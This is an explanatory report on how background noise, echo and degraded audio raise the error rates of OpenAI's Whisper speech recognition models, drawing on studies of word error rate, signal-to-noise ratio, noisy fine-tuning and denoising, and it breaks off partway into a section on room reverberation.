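# How noise, echo and poor audio channels raise the error rates of Whisper speech recognition models, and what this means for security

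## How Whisper turns sound into text and how its errors are counted

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models, which turn recorded speech into text. The AI company OpenAI first released it in 2022. Anyone can download and run the models, and developers have built them into captioning tools and many other products. The larger models get two or three words in a hundred wrong on a clean recording of someone reading aloud. They make more errors, sometimes far more, on speech recorded in a crowded bar, from across a room or over a telephone line, even when nobody is deliberately interfering with the audio.

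These ordinary errors matter for security because other software acts on the transcripts. A platform might run uploaded audio through Whisper and remove recordings whose transcripts look hateful. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) discusses this use as a possible target for attack. Measuring how much damage an attacker can do to such a filter requires a baseline, which is the error rate under given conditions with no attacker present.

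### One clip's path through the model

A seven-second voice memo is stored as a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which the software first resamples the memo to 16,000 numbers per second, which keeps frequencies up to 8,000 Hz and drops everything higher. The model works on windows of exactly 30 seconds, so the software also pads the memo with silence to that length, which makes it 480,000 numbers long.

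The software then converts this list into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. It cuts the audio into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching how finely people hear. The software then takes the logarithm of each value, which compresses the gap between loud and quiet sounds. The result, a log-mel spectrogram, has 80 rows and 3,000 columns.

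Noise causes errors by changing the values in this grid. If a fan is running, its energy falls in the same cells as the voice, and the model receives only the combined value, with nothing to mark which part was speech.

An encoder, the first half of the neural network, processes the spectrogram. Two small convolution layers combine neighbouring columns, and the second halves the number of time steps, leaving 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. Next comes a stack of layers that use the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models. In each layer, every position can use information from every other position in the window, so what the network computes for a muffled syllable depends partly on the clearer speech around it.

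The decoder, the other half of the network, writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, write the general rule for such models as a probability:

P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and yᵢ is the next token. The decoder estimates how likely each possible token is, given the audio and everything it has written so far. If the memo contains "add a teaspoon of thyme", the decoder needs the earlier words to choose between "thyme" and "time", which sound the same. A search procedure usually tracks several candidate transcripts at once and picks the most probable. Olivier and Raj used Whisper's default settings, which in their setup meant five candidates.

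Special tokens before the words mark the start of the transcript, the language, the task (transcription, or translation into English) and whether to include timestamps. If the user does not name the language, a multilingual Whisper model predicts it from the audio, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of the transcript wrong. Another special token marks a window with no speech.

Whisper processes recordings longer than 30 seconds in successive windows. OpenAI trained the model to accept text from the preceding window as extra context, hoping this would help with ambiguous audio, and its software has rules for retrying when a transcript looks suspect. However, the decoder continues to predict plausible words even when the audio contains little usable information, and an early mistake becomes part of the context for what follows.

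### Sizes, versions and training data

OpenAI originally released Whisper in five sizes. Its *Whisper* repository on GitHub now lists a sixth, called turbo, which the software uses by default.

| Model | Parameters | Encoder / decoder layers | English-only version | Approx. GPU memory | Speed relative to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 4 / 4 | yes | 1 GB | 10× |
| base | 74 million | 6 / 6 | yes | 1 GB | 7× |
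| small | 244 million | 12 / 12 | yes | 2 GB | 4× |
| medium | 769 million | 24 / 24 | yes | 5 GB | 2× |
| large | 1,550 million | 32 / 32 | no | 10 GB | 1× |
| turbo | 809 million | 32 / 4 | no | 6 GB | 8× |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The names of the English-only models end in ".en", as in tiny.en. These models tend to do better on English than the multilingual ones, mostly at the two smallest sizes, and the difference is less for the small and medium models.

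The name "large" covers three models with the same parameter count. OpenAI trained large-v2 for 2.5 times as many passes over the data as the original. For large-v3, released in November 2023, it increased the spectrogram from 80 bands to 128 and trained on far more audio. OpenAI's *Whisper* card for large-v3, a documentation page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. OpenAI's *Whisper* card for large-v3-turbo, or turbo, describes it as large-v3 with 28 of its 32 decoder layers removed and some further training to recover lost accuracy. Turbo came out in October 2024 and was OpenAI's first new Whisper model since large-v3, according to Willison's *Whisper large-v3-turbo model*. A "Whisper large" result from 2022 and one from 2025 may well come from different models, which matters when comparing studies.

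Radford and colleagues trained the first models on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English text, 117,000 covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired non-English speech with English translations. This approach is called weak supervision because nobody checked the transcripts one by one. OpenAI used automatic filters to remove the worst transcripts, especially those that other speech recognisers had produced.

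The original Whisper models were trained without data augmentation. Many developers of speech recognisers deliberately add noise or echo to clean training clips to prepare the model for bad audio. Radford and colleagues relied instead on the variety of web recordings in the training data. Large-v2 was trained with SpecAugment, which blanks out random strips of the spectrogram but does not add noise or echo.

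It is hard to say exactly how much of Whisper's robustness comes from its training data. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on subsets of the data and tested them on 12 English datasets. The average error rate was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 10.9% with about 54,000 hours, and 9.9% with the full 681,000 hours. Most of the improvement in English therefore came with the first 54,000 hours, less than a tenth of the data. Acoustic variety in the data is a plausible explanation for the robustness, but this experiment didn't test it because it varied only the amount of audio.

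Large-v3 was trained on a different dataset, which combined one million hours of weakly labelled audio with four million hours transcribed by the earlier model large-v2. Four fifths of the training audio therefore had transcripts written by large-v2, so large-v3 could learn large-v2's mistakes.

### Which OpenAI speech models are current

OpenAI gives away the open Whisper models and also sells transcription as an online service, which includes a hosted version of Whisper called whisper-1. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down whisper-1 on 26 February 2027, along with the GPT-4o transcription models that came after it. As of December 2026, the company's current choices are GPT-Transcribe for finished recordings and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live speech, both of which date from July 2026. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) still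 advised customers in July to keep whisper-1 if they needed ready-made subtitle files, but the shutdown notice makes that advice out of date. In OpenAI's *Audio* reference for developers, GPT-Transcribe is the only model for transcribing files without a shutdown date.

OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-Whisper in May 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* (2026). It shares the Whisper name but is a hosted streaming model, not one of the downloadable ones. Results for the open Whisper models do not apply to it.

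The new services are more accurate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, reported error rates of 9.60% for GPT-Live-Transcribe and 11.65% for GPT-Realtime-Whisper on real-world recordings in nine languages. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe on its own test, higher than the rates for systems from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral, according to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*.

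The open models can still be used, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever OpenAI does with its servers. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed about 7.8 million downloads of turbo alone over a month. Whisper's error rates in bad audio therefore no longer show how well the best available speech recognition performs, but they do describe software that many people run.

### Counting the errors

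The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). It compares the model's output with a reference transcript of what the speaker actually said. A program lines up the two texts so that the fewest possible edits turn one into the other, and then counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where one word replaces another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where the output has an extra word. With N words in the reference,

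WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says the eight words "do not open the front door before noon", and the model writes "do open the front door before new moon". The model has dropped "not", replaced "noon" with "new" and added "moon". That makes one deletion, one substitution and one insertion, so WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Losing "not" reverses the instruction, but it counts as one error, just like the added "moon". Tabrej and colleagues call WER "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

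WER can also exceed 100%. Each substitution or deletion accounts for one word in the reference, so together they can't exceed the number of reference words, but insertions have no such limit. If the speaker says "lights off" and the model writes "thank you all for watching", there are two substitutions and three insertions against two reference words, which gives a WER of 5/2, or 250%. Under one of Olivier and Raj's attacks, tiny.en reached 115%. Because WER includes insertions, subtracting it from 100% does not give the share of words the model got right.

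For languages written without spaces, researchers usually count errors in characters rather than words and report a character error rate (CER). With either measure, they normally remove differences in capitalisation, punctuation and number format before counting, so that "10" for "ten" is not counted as an error.

Radford and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that human listeners have a WER of 5.8% on the clean test portion of LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of people reading audiobooks. Large-v2 scores 2.7% on it. These figures cover the whole test set, so they don't show how the errors are distributed. A WER of 20% might mean one wrong word in every five throughout, or four perfect clips and a fifth, equally long, that came out as nonsense. The second case may be easier to live with for a person skimming meeting notes, since the nonsense is obvious, but it may be worse for a machine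 carrying out commands.

Bad audio's effect on WER can be measured in absolute or relative terms, and the two measures can rank models differently. Absolute degradation is the rise in percentage points, and relative degradation is that rise as a share of the WER on clean audio. If a large model's WER goes from 2% to 10% and a small model's goes from 6% to 20%, the small model has the larger absolute rise (14 points against 8), but the large model has the larger relative rise (400% against 233%). For someone who has to act on the transcript, the final WER of 10% or 20% probably matters more than either measure.

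### Measuring the noise

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

Power here is the average of the squared sample values. Olivier and Raj use an equivalent form, 20(log₁₀‖x‖ − log₁₀‖δ‖), where x is the original recording, δ is the sound added to it, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared sample values. The factor is 20 instead of 10 because power grows with the square of amplitude.

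The ratio of speech power to noise power is 10 raised to the power SNR/10, where SNR is in decibels. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. A lower SNR means worse audio, and going from 40 dB to 20 dB multiplies the noise power by 100 if the speech power stays the same.

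In a typical test, researchers measure the power of a clean clip, scale a noise recording to reach the SNR they want and add the two together. Radford and colleagues set the noise level separately for each clip, so quiet readers got less noise than loud ones. The method is easy to repeat, but SNR is an average over time and frequency. A door slam and a steady hum can have the same SNR over ten seconds, even though the slam may obscure only one word and the hum overlaps with all of them.

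Reverberation is sound that reaches the microphone after reflecting off walls, floors and furniture, which makes each syllable trail into the next. Because it consists of delayed copies of the speech itself, researchers describe it with its own measures, mainly how long the sound takes to die away and how much of the sound comes directly from the speaker.

### Three things called robustness

Researchers often call Whisper "robust", and Olivier and Raj point out that the word covers separate properties.

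A model is robust to new datasets if it performs well on recordings unlike those it trained on. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper large-v2 with another speech model, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. Across a range of datasets that included telephone calls, meetings and dinner parties, the average error rate was 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0 and 12.8% for Whisper. This is strong evidence that Whisper adapts well to unfamiliar material, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the datasets differ in accent, vocabulary and speaking style as well as in sound quality.

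A model is robust to random noise if its errors rise slowly as noise is added to the same speech. The noise might be a hiss or the chatter of a pub. Nobody designed it with the model in mind, so it makes sense to measure the average error over many clips and many stretches of noise.

Adversarial robustness means that a model holds up when someone computes a disturbance for the specific purpose of making it fail. The average no longer matters here. Olivier and Raj's attack searches for the sound δ that solves

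max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

where f is the model, x the recording, y the correct transcript, L a measure of how badly the model does, and ε a limit that keeps δ very quiet. In other words, it looks for the worst disturbance of a given size, and random noise will almost never happen to be that one.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Olivier and Raj compared Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio, with a conventional model trained only on LibriSpeech. In white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies, Whisper small did considerably better than the conventional model, which is roughly the same size. Under attacks meant only to garble the transcript, the two did about equally badly. The training that helped Whisper with white noise gave it no visible protection against these attacks.

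Whisper's error rate "before any attack" includes errors caused by random noise, echo and channel effects such as telephone compression, clipping and dropouts. All of these can ruin a transcript without anyone intending it.

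## Background noise

Mild background noise barely raises Whisper's error rate, but the rate rises steeply once the noise is nearly as loud as the voice. The steep rise starts at lower noise levels for some types of noise and some languages than for others. It is hard to prevent because cleaning the audio before transcription often makes the transcript worse.

### How noise covers speech

When speech and noise fall in the same cell of the spectrogram, their powers roughly add. Whisper receives the logarithm of the sum, so noise distorts some cells much more than others. Noise raises the value by only about 0.4 dB in a cell where the speech has ten times its power, and by 3 dB where the two are equal. Where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, the speech barely affects the value, an effect acousticians call masking. Doubling the speech power in that cell would raise the value by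 less than 0.4 dB, compared with 3 dB without noise.

Loud vowels stay recognizable in noise that masks faint consonants. Most of a vowel's energy sits at low and middle pitches, while sounds like "f", "s" and "th" are weak hisses with much of their energy at higher pitches. White noise masks these hisses most because the wide mel bands at the top of the spectrogram collect more of it than the narrow ones below. "Fin", "thin" and "sin" start to look alike, while their shared vowel still stands out.

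Traffic noise is mostly low-pitched rumble from engines and tyres. It can drown out the hum of the vocal cords that separates "zip" from "sip" while leaving the hiss of an "s" untouched. Competing voices occupy the same frequencies as the main speaker's voice and rise and fall at the same pace. A single background talker leaves gaps in which the main speaker can be heard, while a large crowd fills most of them. However, Whisper may transcribe a single background talker instead of the main speaker.

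Other speech software also does worse with a babble of voices than with other noise. *Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement* (2026) covers models that clean up speech or estimate how the speaker's mouth is moving. At −5 dB, the best model's cleaned speech scored about 17% higher on a standard quality measure when the noise wasn't babble. These models don't recognise speech, so the size of that gap doesn't apply to Whisper.

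For steady noises, the distribution across pitches may matter less than this account suggests. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a study of robots that communicate by sound, includes a test of Whisper on computer-generated speech at 5 dB. The character error rate was 7.9% in Gaussian noise, a kind of white noise, 9.2% in pink noise, which has equal energy in each octave, and 8.6% in brown noise, which has even more of its energy at low pitches. These differences are small, and the test used only one synthetic voice, so it is weak evidence either way.

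### From nearly flat to steep

Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) measured Whisper's errors in Sundanese, a language of western Java, at nine noise levels in *ASR Under Noise*. The released large-v3 was too inaccurate to test this way, with a word error rate of 78.9% even on clean recordings, so they first trained it further on about 60 hours of clean Sundanese speech. They then tested it on speakers who weren't in the training data, adding noises such as booms, clangs and the sound of public spaces to the recordings.

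The retrained model's WER was 3.7% on clean speech, 3.9% at 20 dB and 4.9% at 10 dB. At 10 dB, the noise has a tenth of the speech's power, and it added only about one error per hundred words. WER then rose to 7.1% at 5 dB, 12.8% at 0 dB, 32.8% at −5 dB and 79.1% at −10 dB. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 15 dB raised WER by about a third of a percentage point, while lowering it from −5 dB to −10 dB raised WER by 46 points.

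The flat stretch probably exists because clean speech contains more information than Whisper needs. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its method discards three quarters of the 1,500 positions that the encoder normally passes to the decoder, with no retraining. This added 0.9 points to large-v3's WER on clean audiobook speech, but 28.6 points when the speech was mixed with white noise at 0 dB. Noise seems to remove the spare information first, after which any further loss causes errors.

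The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which Whisper's errors rise sharply depends on the test. In *The Talking Robot*, its character error rate was 0.1% on clean synthetic speech. With a mixture of white, pink and brown noise, the rate was 5.4% at 10 dB, 7.6% at 5 dB and 35.8% at 0 dB. A result at a single SNR can therefore make the same model look nearly immune to noise or nearly useless, depending on whether that SNR is above or below the point where errors rise sharply.

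### OpenAI's test and its rivals

Radford and colleagues published the first noise test of Whisper along with the original models in 2022. They added white noise and pub noise, which combined ambient sound with the indistinct chatter of a crowded bar or restaurant, to LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. They ran the same audio through 14 other models, all of which had trained at least partly on LibriSpeech, including two from NVIDIA that had trained on a mixture of datasets.

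At 40 dB, where the noise is barely audible, many of the other models beat Whisper, as expected of models trained on recordings much like the test. All the models deteriorated quickly as the noise increased, and in pub noise below 10 dB every other model did worse than Whisper. The model with the second-best score in light noise, whose final round of training used only LibriSpeech, deteriorated even faster than the NVIDIA models.

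This was good evidence that broad training data helps, but weaker evidence that Whisper handles noise better than other recognisers in general, because most of the models it was compared with had been trained on audiobooks. *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, by Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, later compared Whisper with stronger models, including several Conformers, networks that combine Transformer layers with convolutions. The test used volunteers' recordings in English, Italian and German, about 13,000 per language, from the public Common Voice collection.

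In white noise, large-v3 was more robust in English, but a Conformer with about a thirteenth as many parameters was more robust in Italian and German. This comparison is also uneven, but this time the Conformers had the advantage because they had trained on Common Voice. The researchers also set the noise by its amplitude rather than by SNR, so the test was easier when the speaker was louder.

In a later study, *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) mixed Common Voice speech with office, café and traffic noise from DEMAND, a library of background sound recorded in real places. In the main comparison, which used the models as released, larger models were generally more robust, and recognition was more stable in Italian and German than in English. The researchers hypothesize that this is because Italian and German spelling follows pronunciation more closely,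 so a model that identifies the sounds can usually write the word. However, the recordings in the three languages also differ in other ways, such as the range of accents.

They also estimated how much speech was still audible in each mixture by counting the patches of time and frequency where the voice is louder than the noise, which hearing researchers call glimpses. This estimate helps in judging failures at extreme noise levels. If almost no glimpses remain, the recording no longer contains the words, and a high WER is weak evidence of a poor recogniser.

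### Whisper and human listeners

Audiologists often describe hearing in noise with the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. A lower threshold means better hearing. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper models this kind of test in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, using sentences like those clinics use for patients.

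On unpredictable sentences in US English, the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse with German speech, so it could tolerate only about a third as much noise power. In rooms with echo and noise from one spot, Whisper trailed human listeners in German by at least 5.9 dB.

Hoffner and colleagues also estimate, by adjusting for the language difference, that the same model could outperform people with normal hearing in US English when there is no echo. This extrapolation is hard to reconcile with the mild hearing loss measured on unpredictable English sentences, and the direct measurement probably deserves more weight. The German result and the greater stability that Katkov and colleagues found in German can both be true, because the two groups asked different questions. A model can lose accuracy slowly as noise rises and still need a much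 better SNR than a person does to recognize half the words.

Whisper did better against human listeners in an experiment that Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff published in 2024. They played English sentences to native British listeners, to Whisper and to wav2vec 2.0, masked by pub noise or by a steady noise with the same overall spectrum as speech. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, gives the main conclusion in its title. The choice of sentences may explain some of the disagreement with the hearing-test result, because the decoder can infer a masked word from the words around it only when the sentence is predictable.

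Even at similar error rates, people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Listeners who missed part of a sentence often wrote down a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 frequently produced gibberish, which is easy to spot. Whisper tended to write full, grammatical sentences, with completely wrong words in place of the parts it missed.

### Crowds, traffic and ambulances

The most detailed test of everyday noise types comes from *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, by Moser, Stanic and Sariyar. They synthesised speech for 99 German emergency conversations and mixed each one with four kinds of noise at five levels, from about 18 dB down to −2 dB. They ran the resulting 1,980 recordings through six recognisers, including OpenAI's large-v3, turbo and medium Whisper models and two adaptations of Whisper.

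Noise from crowded indoor public spaces, such as train stations, raised WER the most. Averaged over all six systems and all noise levels, WER was 7.9 points higher in this noise than in traffic noise. Compared with traffic noise, the engine, road vibration and siren heard inside an ambulance raised WER by 1.9 points, and indoor chatter raised it by 0.7.

WER again rose more steeply as the noise got louder. Compared with the quietest setting, it was 0.4 points higher at 13 dB, 1.8 at 8 dB, 6.2 at 3 dB and 19.6 at −2 dB. Moser and colleagues call 3 dB the tipping point.

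Chatter did surprisingly little damage, given that voices should mask other voices well. Moser and colleagues attribute this to the chatter being intermittent, while the station noise was dense and continuous. Station recordings also contain a lot of echo. But the chatter and traffic noises came from just two items in a BBC sound library, so the ranking may partly reflect those particular recordings. The averages also cover all six systems, not Whisper alone, and one of those systems did very badly throughout.

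The synthetic voices could have made the measured error rates too high or too low. They lack the natural rhythm of the speech that recognisers train on, which may make them harder to transcribe. But they also lack the gasps, slurring and pained speech of real emergency calls, which could well produce more errors.

Some of the errors would matter a great deal to a patient. In station noise, "intravenous" became "intranasal", and "oxygen mask" became "oxygen mass". Typical errors in background chatter were more minor, such as "the patient" for "patient". Moser and colleagues also used a model that turns text into a list of numbers to score how close each transcript was in overall meaning to the original. At −2 dB this score fell by only 0.041 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a transcript can evidently keep its general meaning and still give the wrong route for a drug.

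Noise may do less harm than WER implies to software that needs only the general meaning. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) covers systems in which Whisper transcribes a spoken question and a language model then answers it. With a babble of many voices at 0 dB, one such system lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, depending on the task. Models that process speech directly lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tasks. On one of these, Google's Gemini was more accurate than the Whisper-based system without noise but less accurate with it, because Gemini dropped from 90.4% to 80.2% while the Whisper-based system lost 2.6 points.

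### What the encoder does with the noise

*Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) showed that Whisper's encoder keeps information about background sounds through all its layers. The decoder therefore receives different input for the same sentence when it is spoken in a library and when it is spoken beside a motorway, which an engineer designing a noise-proof recogniser might want to avoid.

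Researchers kept Whisper large's parameters fixed and fed it short clips from ESC-50, a collection of 50 types of environmental sound such as church bells and barking dogs. For each of the encoder's 32 layers, they trained a linear classifier to identify the sound from that layer's output. If the encoder had discarded this information, the classifier would have done little better than guessing, which gives 2% accuracy. Using the last layer alone, it was right 87% of the time. In the other speech models they tested, accuracy dropped in the deeper layers, which is consistent with those models gradually discarding whatever isn't speech.

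Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper first encodes what kind of noise is present and then recognises the speech in light of it. To test this, they measured how much Whisper's WER rose between 20 dB and −10 dB for each of the 50 sounds, and how well the classifier could identify each sound. Whisper was generally more robust to sounds that the classifier could identify, and was not robust to the rest. Some easily identified sounds still ruined the transcript, presumably because they covered too much of the speech.

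There is solid evidence that Whisper's encoder contains information about background noise, but the claim that Whisper uses this information to recognise speech rests on a correlation. A sound with a distinctive pattern might be easy both to identify and to separate from speech, even if Whisper doesn't use the noise information. Settling this would take an experiment that removes the noise information from the encoder and checks whether the transcripts get worse.

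The information in Whisper's encoder can also be used to label background sounds. Gong and colleagues added a small network to the frozen encoder, creating a system that transcribes speech and labels background sounds in one pass, with less than 1% extra computation.

More recent work shows that a large change inside the encoder need not mean many wrong words. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter than the Room*, tested eight speech encoders, including those of Whisper medium and large-v2. They averaged each encoder's output over a whole recording to get one long list of numbers, a vector, and compared the vectors with and without added noise. Their measure of the difference, which they call drift, is

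d(e, e′) = 1 − (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖)

where e is the vector for the original recording and e′ the one for the noisy version. Drift is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they turn apart. For scale, they measured the drift between two takes of an actor saying the same sentence in the same way.

Kovalev and Manocha added continuous noise to the pauses between words. Noise 4 to 18 dB below the recording's own background hiss was enough to change the outputs of the two Whisper encoders as much as switching to another take did. Some of the change also spread into the parts of the output that represent speech, which makes sense because every position in a Transformer can draw on every other.

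Kovalev and Manocha then moved the same sounds from the pauses onto the words. At quiet to moderate levels, noise in the pauses usually caused more drift, but noise over the words caused more errors. With dense sounds at 20 dB, WER rose by 5.6 points when the noise overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when it fell in the pauses. These figures are averages over seven encoders, each connected to a small recogniser that the researchers trained. They are not error rates for Whisper with its own decoder, which could respond differently to noise in a pause.

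One possible explanation, which Kovalev and Manocha propose but haven't tested, is geometrical. If a later stage computes a score w · e + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant, then noise that moves the vector from e to e′ changes the score by w · (e′ − e). If the move is at right angles to w, the score stays the same however far the vector moves. This explanation would fit Gong and colleagues' results, since an encoder could then store a detailed description of the background in directions that have little effect on the choice of words.

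Drift is still a useful warning sign in one situation, when noise runs through the whole recording. In that case, the sounds that caused more drift also tended to cause more errors, with rank correlations averaging between 0.81 and 0.88 over four tasks.

### Training on noisy speech

Developers can fine-tune a model, or continue its training, on noisy recordings. Pranida and colleagues did this for Sundanese and Javanese. They fine-tuned one version of each model on clean speech and another on the same speech mixed with noise at levels from −20 dB to 20 dB. They then tested both versions on kinds of noise that neither had been trained on.

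The table gives their results for Javanese, as WER in per cent.

| SNR | tiny, clean training | tiny, noisy training | large-v3, clean training | large-v3, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 60.4 | 65.1 | 21.1 | 22.5 |
| 20 dB | 63.2 | 67.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| 10 dB | 72.2 | 73.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| 5 dB | 84.0 | 80.0 | 30.4 | 28.4 |
| 0 dB | 101.5 | 90.9 | 41.0 | 35.2 |
| −10 dB | 148.9 | 108.6 | 98.3 | 68.5 |
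| −20 dB | 121.8 | 108.6 | 119.1 | 219.1 |

Training on noisy speech lowered the WER of both tiny and large-v3 at signal-to-noise ratios from 5 dB down to −10 dB. At −15 dB and −20 dB it still helped tiny but made large-v3 worse, and it made both models less accurate on clean speech. For tiny, the benefit looks too small to justify that loss. Its WER at 0 dB fell from 101.5% to 90.9%, which is still unusable, while its WER on clean recordings rose 4.7 points. Large-v3's WER rose 1.4 points on clean speech but fell 5.8 points at 0 dB and almost 30 points at −10 dB.

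The tradeoff was even better in Sundanese, where noisy training cut large-v3's WER at −10 dB from 79.1% to 32.2% and raised its clean WER only from 3.7% to 4.1%. A developer whose users mostly speak in quiet rooms might reasonably use noisy training for Sundanese but not for Javanese.

Some of the Javanese results look strange. At −20 dB, noisy training almost doubled large-v3's WER, to 219%. Both versions were useless at that noise level, and a WER that high means the model was inserting large amounts of text that nobody said. Turbo with clean training had a WER of 24.1% on clean speech but 71.9% at 20 dB, a jump that none of the other models showed. A fault in one test run may have caused this, so noisy training may not explain all of turbo's apparent improvement.

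The type of noise used in training also affects performance. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) compares medium-sized models after fine-tuning on 50 hours of speech with different noises, in a task that produced Hindi text. Whisper did worst when trained with Gaussian noise and somewhat better with pink noise. Recordings from 12 real environments worked better than either, and simulated noise imitating such environments worked about as well as the recordings. This is convenient for developers, who can generate as much simulated noise as they like. The results also suggest that a test using only white noise may poorly predict performance in the street.

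Fine-tuning also adapts the decoder to the vocabulary and style of the new recordings along with their noise, so a model fine-tuned on noisy English may get worse at other languages. Tables of error rates in noise don't show this effect.

### Cleaning the audio first

Noise reduction usually raises Whisper's error rate, although it seems like a simpler fix because it doesn't require changing the model. A typical program estimates how much of the energy in each cell of a spectrogram is speech, turns down the cells that look like noise, and converts the result back into sound. This often helped older recognisers, many of which were trained on clean speech.

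Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested MetricGAN+, a widely used noise-reduction program, on 500 mock medical consultations. They used large-v3 and three other recognisers to transcribe each recording with and without noise reduction, in its original form and under nine noise conditions. Noise reduction increased the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, measured by a form of WER that ignores harmless differences such as "5 mg" for "five milligrams".

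With hospital background noise at 10 dB, large-v3's error rate was 8.8% on the noisy audio and 25.8% on the cleaned audio. At 50 dB, where there was almost no noise to remove, cleaning still raised the error rate from 6.5% to 9.8%. The largest increase from cleaning was 34.9 points, with the strongest white noise.

*Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six noise-reduction methods with Whisper large-v3 on English sentences at SNRs from −7.5 dB to 17.5 dB. All six improved the standard measures of sound quality, but five raised Whisper's WER above the 6.54% it scored on the unprocessed audio. MetricGAN+ did particularly badly, raising it to 10.59%. Only MossFormerGAN lowered it, to 6.05%.

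Huo and colleagues then tested what happens when the program applies only part of its correction. The program normally multiplies the strength of each cell by a factor A. They replaced A with A^α, where α = 1 applies the full correction and α = 0 applies none. If A is 0.01, the full correction turns the cell down by 40 dB, while α = 0.25 turns it down by only 10 dB.

Whisper's WER was 6.44% with no correction and 6.46% with the full correction from a noise-removal program called FRCRN, but a partial correction (α = 0.25) lowered it to 5.57%. The older recogniser wav2vec 2.0 did best with nearly the full correction (α = 0.85), which cut its WER from 17.13% to 10.20%. FRCRN was therefore clearly removing noise, but Whisper had much less to gain from this. Huo and colleagues chose the best α using the same recordings on which they reported the result, so the gain in real use is likely to be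 smaller. On a set of recordings with added echo, the best setting lowered Whisper's WER only from 24.02% to 23.97%.

Newer technology has not solved the problem. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) processed noisy English and Bengali speech with SAM-Audio, a large model that extracts a sound the user describes in words from a mixture, before transcribing it with five sizes of Whisper. WER rose in every case. It went from 10.5% to 21.7% for base on English, and from 65.8% to 77.4% for large-v3 on Bengali.

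Some of the study's English results call for caution. On the unmodified audio, small and large-v3 had WERs of 110% and 119%, while base had a WER of 10.5% on the same recordings. Noise can't explain that difference, so an error in the set-up seems likely. The results for tiny and base are more believable and show the same trend as the other studies.

There are two plausible reasons why cleaning hurts. Denoisers remove faint parts of the speech along with the noise and add artefacts of their own, and Whisper's training data contained a great deal of ordinary noise but probably much less denoised speech. Cleaning may also remove information the model uses, if Gong and colleagues are right that Whisper takes background noise into account when it recognises speech. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

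Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise and echo by default before an application receives the audio, to make it more pleasant for people to listen to. A developer who feeds that audio to Whisper may be adding errors without knowing that suppression is on. The developer can check by transcribing a small set of recordings with suppression on and off and comparing the error rates, then repeating the comparison whenever the microphone software or the model changes.

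## Echo and distance from the microphone

Echo raises Whisper's error rate even in a quiet room. When researchers add simulated echo to recordings of people reading aloud, the error rates of the larger Whisper models rise by only a few percentage points. In real meetings, replacing a headset with a single distant microphone raises the error rate by about twenty points or more. Much of that increase comes from other things that change with distance, such as how much background noise and overlapping speech the microphone picks up.

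### How a room copies the voice

When a balloon pops in a stairwell, a microphone picks up the bang directly, then its repeated reflections off the walls. If the bang were perfectly short, the recording would be the room impulse response, which shows how strong each copy of the sound is and how late it arrives. The response depends on where the source and the microphone are, so moving the microphone by a metre changes it.

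If x is the list of speech samples and h is the room impulse response, the microphone records

y[n] = Σₖ x[k] h[n − k]

This operation is convolution. Each speech sample x[k] produces a copy of the impulse response that starts at time k and is scaled by x[k]. The microphone records the sum of these copies.

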